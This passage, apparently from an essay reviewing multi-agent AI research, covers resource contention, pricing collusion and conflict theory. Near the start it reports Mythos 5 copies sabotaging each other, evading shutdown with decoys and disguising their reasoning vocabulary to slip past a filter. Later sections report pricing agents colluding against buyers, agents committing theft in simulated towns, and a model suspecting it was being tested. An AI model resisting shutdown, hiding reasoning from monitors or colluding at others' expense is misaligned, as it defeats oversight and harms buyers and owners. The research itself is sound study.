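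Anthropic says that something it saw in a real deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't identify the case. A likely candidate appears in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Many copies of the model were solving maths problems when a fault placed some of them in the same folder, where they shared files and a usage limit on certain services. They began shutting one another down, and used disguises and decoys to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly inferred that a filter was reacting to words in their reasoning and decided to disguise their vocabulary.

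Anthropic calls such conflicts very rare and found only this one while monitoring its internal use of the model. Accidentally sharing a workspace was enough to cause the conflict, even though nothing in the maths problems set the agents against each other. Agents may therefore come into conflict even when their owners are not opposed.

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now routinely run several agents at once on the same code, documents or groups of servers. Locking a file while one agent uses it works poorly, because an agent may spend minutes thinking and hold up all the others. The paper instead proposes notifying an agent when another agent's change conflicts with its plan, and letting it repair the affected part of its work. This could have prevented the misunderstanding over the maths problems. It would help less when the agents' owners want different things,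 since each agent would probably repair the program by restoring its own version.

Mythos 5 may also have suspected that it was being tested. The system card reports that it considers this possibility somewhat more often than many recent Claude models do, and three contradictory rewrites on one server could well look suspicious. When Anthropic artificially reduced this awareness in other tests, the model's behaviour didn't change dramatically. This offers mild reassurance that such suspicion didn't distort the 98% figure much.

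### Tests with other models

No other laboratory seems to have published a replication of the language experiment. In the closest independent test, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, 2026) gave pairs of agents tasks that conflict but that one program can satisfy. For example, one owner wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants the option to sort it in descending order. A single line of code can do both, but if each agent rewrites that line for its own owner, the two versions clash.

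The study includes 85 such pairs of tasks. When a single copy of Claude Opus 4.8 received both tasks in a pair, it satisfied both owners 62% of the time. When two copies worked at the same time without knowing about each other, the figure fell to 16%, and the combined program usually satisfied only one owner. Three open-weight models showed a similar drop, from an average of 60% to 19%, so the problem is not specific to Claude.

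Telling an agent that another existed made no significant difference. Letting agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and made the work more expensive. They mostly discussed the right things, but some read their messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Taking turns worked better, succeeding in around half of cases, but with a hundred agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

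Mediratta and colleagues' results show that an owner can lose out without any sabotage. Each agent generally completed its own task, and the loss appeared only when someone combined their work. An owner might not learn of the conflict until a feature stopped working, whereas the fights on Anthropic's server were easy to detect.

The pairs in that study, like the trios in the language experiment, ran on a single model. *The Troy Moment* (2026) comes closer to testing a mix of models. It gave teams of three agents a shared workspace, a message board and a task that they apparently couldn't complete within the rules. Agents usually checked one another's claims before acting on them, and in mixed teams different agents helped to diagnose the problem, escalate it and set norms. But these agents were not working for owners with opposed goals. Repeating the language experiment with models from several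 developers would show whether agents still accept a tournament when a different model proposes it, and whether the losers still keep their word.

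## Agents sharing a resource too small for all of them

The agents on Anthropic's server sabotaged each other because only one of them could succeed. Seven electric cars sharing two charging points have a milder conflict, since any two can charge at once and the others can come back later. Their agents still have to keep too many cars from arriving at once, possibly without knowing what the other agents will choose.

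The economist W. Brian Arthur made this problem famous in 1994 with a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week, 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the bar is pleasant only if no more than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everybody shares turns out wrong, because if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect an empty bar, it fills up. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* recounts that Arthur simulated customers who used a variety of simple forecasting rules, and attendance came to fluctuate around 60 without anyone arranging it. When the bar has room for exactly half the customers, researchers call the problem the minority game, because whoever makes the less popular choice wins. *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that results about the minority game also apply to the bar.

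### Seven agents and two places

In March 2026, the physicist Neil Johnson of George Washington University had seven small language models, of the kind that could run inside a phone, a car or a drone, repeatedly decide whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. An agent scored +1 if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when it was overloaded, and −1 otherwise. In the classical bar game, which *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes, an agent that stays home scores 0 whether or not the bar is overcrowded.

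Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the first, the agents use no language model, and each tosses a coin with the same weighting. At the second, each agent's coin has its own weighting. The third and fourth levels introduce language models, differences between those models, and individual learning from wins and losses. At the fifth, the agents can also form tribes that act together.

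The coins at the first level are weighted so that average demand equals capacity. With two places, each agent goes with probability 2/7. Nobody goes in 9.5% of rounds, one agent goes in 26.6% and exactly two go in 31.9%. In the remaining rounds, about 32%, three or more go and overload the resource.

Johnson found that model diversity and learning led to more overloads when places were scarce, but reduced overloads almost to zero when places were plentiful. Tribes had the opposite effect, making overloads less common when places were scarce and slightly more common when they were plentiful. The effects reversed when there were about half as many places as agents. Johnson concludes that an operator who knows the ratio of places to agents can tell in advance whether more sophisticated agents will help.

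### What happens when agents act in blocs

To see why capacity matters so much, suppose that the agents belong to blocs, and each bloc tosses one coin for all its members. Average demand is the same as before, but it now swings more widely. The usual measure of this is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. A bloc of three adds either three agents or none, so it contributes nine times as much variance as one agent. With p as the probability of going, the variance of total demand is

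p × (1 − p) × (sum of the squared bloc sizes)

The sum of the squared bloc sizes is 7 for seven independent agents, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for blocs of three, three and one, and 49 for a single bloc of seven. The table shows how often each arrangement would overload the resource.

| | Seven independent agents | Blocs of 3, 3 and 1 | One herd of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared bloc sizes | 7 | 19 | 49 |
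| 2 places, p = 2/7 | 32% | 49% | 29% |
| 2 places, p = 1/2 | 77% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 places, p = 1/2 | 6% | 25% | 50% |

Higher variance can make overloads larger without making them more frequent. At p = 2/7, the herd overloads two places slightly less often than independent agents do, but each overload involves all seven agents, and both places are empty in the other 71% of rounds. On a power grid, one surge of that size could do more damage than several small ones.

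The last two rows fit Johnson's result for tribes. At p = 1/2, an average of 3.5 agents want a place in each round. This exceeds a capacity of two, so independent agents overload the resource in most rounds, while blocs produce some rounds in which many agents stay away together. A capacity of five easily covers average demand, but blocs do harm by creating peaks that independent agents rarely reach.

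Blocs may also move in opposition, with one going when the other stays. If two blocs of three do this and the seventh agent does as it likes, demand is always three or four. This split prevents every overload when there are five places but causes one every time when there are only two. Johnson puts the crossover at the capacity where opposing blocs first fit, which for seven agents is three or four places.

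### Winning without getting a place

Some of Johnson's agents won 84% of the time while the system overloaded 92% of the time, because staying away from an overloaded resource counts as a win. An agent that uses the resource can win only in the 8% of rounds without an overload, so if both figures cover the same rounds, at least 76 of those 84 percentage points came from staying away. If the resource were a car charger, an agent could win this way and still leave its owner's battery flat. Under the classical payoffs, the same agent would have earned something in at most 8% of rounds.

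The comparison between levels also favours the coin-tossers, because they start with the right probability and the payoffs don't lead other agents to it. With two places, going and staying away win equally often when each agent goes with a probability of about 0.34, and the resource then overloads in about 45% of rounds. Agents that perfectly understood their incentives could therefore do worse than the coin-tossers. But they would overload the resource about half as often as in Johnson's 92% case, so the payoffs explain only part of the problem.

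Tribe formation is a mechanism that Johnson adds at the fifth level and can switch off, although he describes the tribes as emerging spontaneously. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how tribes affect a shared resource than of how often agents would form them. The agents differ in model and disposition, but they all score points in the same way, so their owners, if they had any, would disagree only about who gets a place. That resembles cars competing for a charger, but the experiment doesn't cover owners with different aims.

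### Larger models and the same bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, February 2026), a companion study, used the same payoffs with larger models. In its 43 games, three or four agents competed for one or two places. With four agents and two places, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4 Turbo overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 did so in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by fair coin flips would overload it 31.25% of the time.

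Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models may reason alike and so act alike. They acknowledge that the games varied in several ways at once, including the personality in each agent's prompt and how they added randomness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Personality had a large effect. In games with three agents and one place, groups of larger models overloaded it in 25% of rounds when told to be cautious and in 89% when told to be optimistic.

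The optimists could cause this even by choosing independently. They asked for the place about 90% of the time, and three independent agents asking that often would overload it in 97% of rounds. By Mori and Johnson's measure, the optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated. The "tribes" in this study also differ from Johnson's blocs, because they are categories of agents that behaved similarly in separate games. Nearly half of the 154 agents fell into a category that asked in 85% of rounds on average and seldom got a place. A quarter fell into one that asked so rarely that some of its members went 100 rounds without a place.

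Overloading two places takes at least three of the four agents, so an overload rate of 72.5% means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent games with larger models in a category whose 42 members averaged 21%. If these are the same games, the two figures cannot both be right. I would not rely on this study to show that larger models share resources worse than smaller ones.

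### When everyone acts on the same good news

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), a study of computer servers, provides better evidence of agents moving together. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B could process two jobs a round. A was down at first and then recovered enough to process six, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down.

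Agents were slow to discover that A had recovered unless they knew it could. In one version of the test, adding 69 words about how A might recover cut GPT-6 Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%. Discovering the recovery then created a new problem. To isolate it, the researchers started agents from a fixed point, with nine jobs left, one round to go, and two servers that could finish eight jobs between them. Every agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

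GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 sent all nine jobs to A every time. GPT-6 Luna did so almost every time, as did Claude Opus 5.5 apart from a few refusals to answer. All four models finished about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers, but it sent most jobs to the smaller one and finished 4.9 on average.

An agent that expected the others to choose A could have chosen B and finished its job for certain, instead of having a six in nine chance at A. So its owner's interest and the group's were aligned, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agents served neither. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were still competing didn't solve this. Nine agents that each independently chose A with a probability of 0.74 would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

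Ezaki and colleagues then added an unexplained number to each prompt. When each agent in a group saw a different number, Sol's average rose from 6 jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.12, because some groups sent most of their jobs to the smaller server. The overall share of jobs going to each server was almost identical in the two conditions, so the results depended on whether agents in the same group saw different numbers.

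This trick doesn't work with every model. Haiku kept choosing A whatever its number, and Luna nearly always chose A too. Haiku spread its jobs fully only when the researchers gave it an explicit rule to choose B if its number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. That raised its average to 7.46. The rule couldn't guarantee eight, because some groups had more agents below 0.22 than others.

Crowding also did no harm when only six jobs remained, or when the agents could finish in a second round. An operator with spare capacity or loose deadlines may therefore not notice that its agents all behave alike until a busy day.

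### A warning that drivers should not have believed

Agents can also crowd together because they are thinking about one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each journey took 20 minutes plus up to 80 more, depending on the share of drivers on the same road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes.

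The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch. About 96% of the agents used the same road, and journeys averaged 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver who switched would have cut the journey from 95 minutes to 26. Hardly any did, because they expected a crowd on the other road, when the warning had in fact kept drivers off it. The jam lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

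People given the same messages did much better. Groups of 20 stayed close to an even split whether or not they saw the warning, and averaged about 62 minutes. Unlike the agents, the people varied in their habits. Some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, which probably kept the groups balanced.

In mixed groups, the people benefited from the agents' mistake. With 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes on the road, while the agents averaged 80. If the agents had been driving for real owners, those owners would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the people who drove themselves.

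The size of the effect depends on the model. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. Journeys also grew longer with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about three and five minutes respectively. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, at its default level of reasoning crowded onto one road even without the warning, so newer models with reasoning are not reliably safer here.

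### Different models can make the same choice

Using agents from several developers may not be enough to get varied behaviour. A third study, *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), gave agents a task in which the group did best if a third of them took part. Some models based their decision on an ID number in the prompt, and usually took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own random ID, this worked about as well as choosing at random. When four copies of GPT-6 Sol saw the same ID, all four made the same choice in 91% of groups, compared with the 19% that independent choices would produce.

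Sol and two Gemini models also agreed with each other on more than 90% of the IDs for most targets tested. This suggests that a mixed group of Sol and Gemini agents could move together almost as closely as copies of one model, though the researchers didn't test mixed groups. Telling agents to choose randomly and independently reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

How software presents information to AI agents can matter as much as which model they use. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) report in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* that GPT agents synchronized when they saw the others' positions as numerical summaries, but not when they saw histograms. Claude did the reverse in one of the two main settings. Operators therefore need to test groups of agents with the information they will see in use, since a group that stays varied with one display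 may synchronize with another.

### Millions of requests for 117 jobs

In the Anthropic study that contained the language conflict, copies of a model also made very similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of work on shared code. Agents given no guidance on topic repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could communicate, all the agents defected at the same moment, which lowered their total rewards. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to be much more alike than people in the same situation.

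In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

More varied agents might have flooded the queue too, though Anthropic attributes the failure to conformity. A driver choosing between the two roads gains by taking the one the others don't, whereas an agent in a queue that picks requests at random gains by asking more often than the others. If two agents each ask once a second, each gets half of the places. If one starts asking 30 times a second, it gets 97% until the other does the same, which returns them to half each with 30 times the traffic.

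That is a cooperation problem, and agents from different developers would have the same reason to join in. The operator can solve it by limiting how often each owner's agents may ask, or by charging for requests, as Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to do. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. An agent would also do very well if it broke the agreement and kept asking 30 times a second after the others had stopped.

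### When it helps for agents to differ

Differences between agents help most when the agents must spread over several options and each does better on a less crowded one. Even small differences can help. In the road experiment, groups of 20 agents averaged 71 minutes when all of them saw numerical traffic reports and 95 minutes when all saw the tip and the warning. When five saw the warning and the other 15 saw the reports, the average was 65 minutes. The warned agents avoided the road that too many of the others favoured.

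Differences between agents don't help if they produce groups that are too big for the resource, as happened with Johnson's opposing tribes when there were two places. They also don't reduce total demand. If all seven agents want a place in nearly every round, it matters little whether their reasons differ.

A different kind of agent can also change how the existing ones behave. *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (Desmarais, Euronews, May 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that the company Emergence AI ran for about two weeks. The agents had to earn energy to survive, and the rules banned theft and violence. The Claude town had no crime, and all its agents survived. The Grok town had 183 crimes in four days before all its agents died, and the Gemini town had more than 680 in 15 days. The ChatGPT agents committed only two crimes,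 but all of them died within a week because they neglected their own survival. A town with a mix of models had 352 crimes and lost seven agents, and the Claude agents in that town committed crimes too. These results are the company's own account of a single run for each set-up, so they show that outcomes can vary widely, but not how much of the variation is due to the model.

Lasting differences between agents can also decide which owners get anything. If the same two of seven agents always go and the other five never do, both places are filled every round without an overload, but five owners get nothing. Random choice is fairer but leaves more places unused. If an overload serves nobody and each of the seven agents goes with a probability of 2/7, an average of only 0.9 of the two places is filled, and each owner gets a place in about 13% of rounds. Taking turns would give each owner a place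 in about 29% of rounds.

A rota needs someone to keep the list and turn away agents that come out of turn, which a charging company can do more easily than seven cars can. A rota also treats every owner's need as equal, so a car with an almost flat battery would have to trade turns with one that could wait.

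## Rival sellers whose pricing agents stop competing

When rival sellers' pricing agents stop undercutting each other, the sellers benefit but buyers pay higher prices. This differs from cars taking turns at a charger, which benefits their owners without harming anyone else.

### How a price floor can hold

Suppose two shops sell the same desk lamp, and each buys it wholesale for 10. Every week, 100 people are willing to pay at least 15 for one. They buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge 15, each sells 50 lamps and makes a profit of 250. But a shop that charged 14.99 would sell all 100 and make 499. The other would then cut its price to 14.98, and so on until both charged about 10 and made almost nothing. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and pricing at cost is its Nash equilibrium.

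If both shops treat 15 as a floor, they make 500 a week between them, all of it from buyers who would otherwise have paid 10. Someone who values a lamp at 13 no longer buys one, so she loses the 3 she would have gained, and nobody else gets it.

Undercutting the floor pays for one week. But suppose the other shop would respond by charging 10 from then on. The shop that undercuts makes nearly 500 once and then nothing, while a shop that keeps to the floor makes 250 every week. If a unit of next week's profit is worth δ today, the floor is worth 250 + 250δ + 250δ² + …, or 250/(1 − δ). That is at least 500 when δ is ½ or more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the general condition, which every seller has to meet:

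δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

D is a seller's profit in the round when it undercuts, C is its profit at the floor, and N is its profit in a price war. For the two shops, the threshold is (500 − 250)/(500 − 0) = ½. More sellers make the floor harder to maintain, because each gets a smaller share of the profit there. The threshold rises to ⅔ for three shops and ⅞ for eight.

Most firms would meet even the higher threshold. A firm that values next year's profit at 90% of this year's values next week's at about 99.8% of this week's, and agents can change prices far more often than weekly. Firms may have more trouble spotting a price cut. If a shop notices an undercut only one time in four, the threshold for two shops rises from ½ to ⅘. Public prices make undercutting easier to notice, so they help sellers enforce a price floor as well as helping buyers compare.

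The condition shows only that a floor can last. The shops could also stay at 10 forever, or settle somewhere in between. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a particular pair of sellers will reach, so researchers have to run the market to find out.

### Anthropic's pricing game

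The August 2026 study in which Anthropic set three agents to rewrite one program also included a Bertrand pricing game. Between three and eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent noted that everybody's wholesale cost was 10 and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". It also offered to coordinate which seller would cover which niche. Dividing a market this way can work even better than a price floor, because a seller alone in its niche has no rival to undercut it.

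Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, and they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this behaviour as collusion. Identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because shops in a price war also end up charging the same amount. Identical prices harm buyers only when they stay above the competitive level.

The agents were doing what their owners would want, at least until a competition authority investigated. They remained under their owners' control and let the owners cooperate at the buyers' expense. Sellers with agents like these have little reason to look for collusion, and buyers never see the agents' private messages.

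### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists worried about this before language models could set prices. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020), Calvano and three co-authors simulated two sellers using Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much profit each price brings in each situation. Lee recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) that these sellers reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, much as the two shops would.

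Later researchers disputed whether such algorithms coordinate or just stop exploring too early. The choice of algorithm also matters. Bichler and colleagues had seven standard learning algorithms sell identical goods, as the two shops do. Excluding one algorithm that often kept prices high, prices ended near cost in 20 of the 21 possible pairings, though some pairings took millions of rounds to get there.

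Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic collusion by large language models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), the agents set prices for 300 rounds, with access to past prices and their own notes from earlier rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. They came closest to the monopoly level, which maximises the sellers' combined profit, when the prompt warned against undermining profitability. They rose less when the prompt mentioned that a lower price could sell more.

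Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of retaliation affected the prices. They rewound finished games, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the next step again. The agent then set a higher price. This result is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, which may not reflect how they chose.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the first prompt still led to higher prices than the second. But only about 5% of games with the first prompt ended above the monopoly price, and the average price with the second prompt was below the competitive level.

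### Sellers with different aims, data and numbers

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and sold products with a unit cost of 1. Buyers in this market don't all switch to the cheapest seller, so the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, is well above cost. The monopoly price is 1.92.

Two patient agents charged an average price of 1.80. The average fell to 1.62 when one agent cared only about the current round, and to 1.58 when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm prevented any stable high price, apparently because the algorithm kept changing its price whatever the other seller did. Pairing a smaller language model with a larger one made almost no difference. They took longer to settle but still averaged 1.78.

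The study also reports that collusion largely disappears as the number of sellers grows. Prices are only 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. But those percentages compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, which is too high for larger markets. The last two columns below use the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the study's demand formula.

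| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price for a market of that size. Buyers paid less with four or five, but the excess with four was about the same as with two. The markets with five never settled, and their figure is the lowest price offered in the final round, which may be lower than what buyers paid. The published percentages therefore overstate how much a fourth or fifth seller protects buyers.

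### Who raises the price and who profits

Rival shops may well buy pricing agents from different AI companies. Lee tested this in four-seller markets, using cheap models from four developers, set to minimum reasoning. Each combination played 20 games of 200 rounds. In the table, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

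| Sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini agents and two Claude agents did better together than four agents of either model. Only the market with one agent of each model was clearly less collusive than the average single-model market, and half of its games ended near the competitive level. The differences for individual pairings could be due to chance after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

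The GPT sellers priced far above the monopoly level and earned less than they would have by competing, so both they and their buyers lost. The same thing happened in four of the all-Gemini games. Every Gemini agent in the study opened at exactly 3.00, and in those four games the price stayed there, leaving each seller with less than half of the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. It looks more like uniformity, since the sellers shared an opening habit and then stopped adjusting.

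The threat of retaliation was also weak. From round 31 on, Gemini lowered its price after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude after 18%. By Lee's figures, a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would raise its profit in that round from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices therefore seem to have lasted partly because few agents seriously tried to undercut them.

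In markets with two Gemini sellers, DeepSeek slightly undercut them, charging 1.79 on average while they charged 1.85, and took much of their profit. A more skilful agent might exploit a passive rival in the same way, but buyers would gain little if it stayed only a few cents below the rival's high price.

Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern when the goods were identical. One agent posted a high price and the other learned to undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost. They also found that the software around a model affects the outcome. Agents that set a price every round from a full record of past prices could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries, and set probabilities for their prices every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards pricing at cost when they faced agents of the same type. An inspector who checked only the model and its prompt could miss this difference.

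### Bans, fines and new sellers

Owners could tell their agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested such a ban on pairs of firms that each chose how much to produce of two goods. The firms could collude by each concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival. The study ran 90 games with no rules, 90 with a ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with a monitoring system that could warn, fine and suspend firms.

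Severe market division occurred in 50% of games with no rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with monitoring. The ban had no reliable effect overall. It reduced Grok-4 Fast's average collusion score from 3.20 to 2.40 on a scale from 0 to 4, but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

The monitoring result needs some caution because the system penalised much the same signs of market division that the study used to measure collusion. Agents could have learned to stay below the system's thresholds without giving buyers much better prices. Total profits fell by 16%, but fines account for some of that. They started at 35% of a round's profit and could reach all of it, and 81 of the 90 games involved at least one warning or penalty.

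Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result. A simple instruction to avoid collusion cut the average price of two GPT-5-mini sellers from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price, each would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so an owner would be tempted to delete the instruction. They doubt that an authority could check for it. They ran only five games per condition. The two studies may disagree because an agent trying to avoid collusion on price can charge less, whereas specialising in one good can look like ordinary business.

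Garra compared three remedies in the market with two DeepSeek sellers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the benchmark for that market.

Damages work if they grow with the overcharge. In the lamp example, each shop overcharges its customers by 250 a week. If courts make a shop pay three times the overcharge, the floor stops being profitable once the chance of having to pay exceeds one in three. The economist Joseph Harrington, whose model Garra adapts, found that a fixed fine alone doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on. But an agent will take damages into account only if its instructions or its measured profits include them, and a real court case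 could come years after the sales.

### What the test markets leave out

A third shop that could buy lamps at 10 might open next door and charge 14. Most of the experiments rule this out by fixing the number of sellers. Garra's extra seller did disrupt high prices, but it chose its own prices at random. A newcomer trying to make a profit might keep to the price floor instead. The existing shops would then have to share their profit with it, and more newcomers could follow until the floor was no longer worth defending. So collusion probably lasts longer where entry is expensive, as it is for airlines.

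Buyers in these markets also follow a fixed demand formula, whereas real buyers can wait, buy in bulk or ask for sealed bids. A large buyer could have its agent negotiate a secret discount, which rival sellers would find hard to detect and punish. Shoppers' agents that compare public prices every minute would make undercutting more rewarding, but sellers could use the same listings to spot a cut and match it before it won many customers.

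Most of the studies use two to five sellers and short prompts, and Lee expects the ranking of models to change as developers release new ones. The experiments show that agents can sustain high prices without instructions to collude, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much a particular shop's customers would overpay.

### Petrol stations, landlords and competition law

The best field evidence concerns older pricing software. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues, in a 2024 study of German petrol stations, found that margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did. Other researchers have found repricing patterns on Amazon that are consistent with collusion without an agreement. Brown and MacKay showed in 2023 that software can raise prices for every seller even if only some can change their prices quickly. Keppo and colleagues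 say that real-world use of language models for pricing is too recent to have produced much public data. They note Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares.

Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms to find collusion. In Anthropic's game, the agents that used a private channel made such an agreement in writing, though no person had intended it. Legal scholars are still debating who should be liable in such cases. The agents that matched public listings made no explicit agreement, so an authority would find their conduct harder to challenge, even if buyers paid just as much.

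Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published a working paper on algorithmic collusion in 2018. The United States Department of Justice has gone further in its case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The proposed settlement, published in 2026, targets the use of competitors' non-public information in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues think their results support this approach, because prices fell when one agent lost access to its rival's past prices. But when they repeated that test with GPT-5-mini, the average price fell only from 2.31 to 2.09, still above the monopoly price. Restrictions on private data also wouldn't stop agents from matching prices that anyone can see.

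In Lee's markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that followed it. If authorities penalised only the firm that led the increase, its rivals would keep the larger profits.

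## AI systems standing in for rival states in a crisis

When rival states avoid a war, almost everyone gains, including the states, whereas customers pay higher prices when rival shops avoid a price war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states so often fail to avoid war. Fighting destroys value, so both sides would do better to agree at the start on whatever division the war would have produced.

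### Why states fight when a deal would be better

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 30.

More generally, let p be the first state's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two states' costs of fighting, as fractions of the prize. Both states prefer peace if the first state's share is between p − c₁ and p + c₂, here 0.3 and 0.7. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

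Fearon sets aside leaders who are willing to go to war because the harm falls on their citizens. Those citizens lack enough control over their government, and an AI agent that faithfully obeyed the government would not solve that problem. He finds three possible reasons for war between states that each act as a single, rational party.

The first is private information, combined with a motive to bluff. If each side is certain of winning, each expects war to be worth 80, and no division of 100 can give both sides 80. With these costs, no deal looks acceptable to both if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140%. Fearon argues that rational states with the same facts would make the same estimate, so if their estimates conflict, one of them must know something the other doesn't, such as the quality of its own forces. It could reveal this, but a weak state gains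 by claiming to be strong, much as the developer gained by exaggerating the value of its project.

States may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the second state's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10% by next year. The first state would promise it 40 next year in return for peace now, because war now is worth only 30 to either of them. But next year the second state would expect to lose 10 by fighting, so the first could break its promise and offer nothing. The second state can foresee this, so it attacks while it still has an even chance of winning. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops AI far beyond human ability.

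Finally, the prize may be impossible to divide, like the Spanish throne that France and Prussia quarrelled over before their war of 1870. Fearon finds this the least convincing reason, because states can compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide up construction contracts without fighting.

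*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### What capable AI agents could change

The essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities. One of the essays, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examines which causes of war would remain among AGIs.

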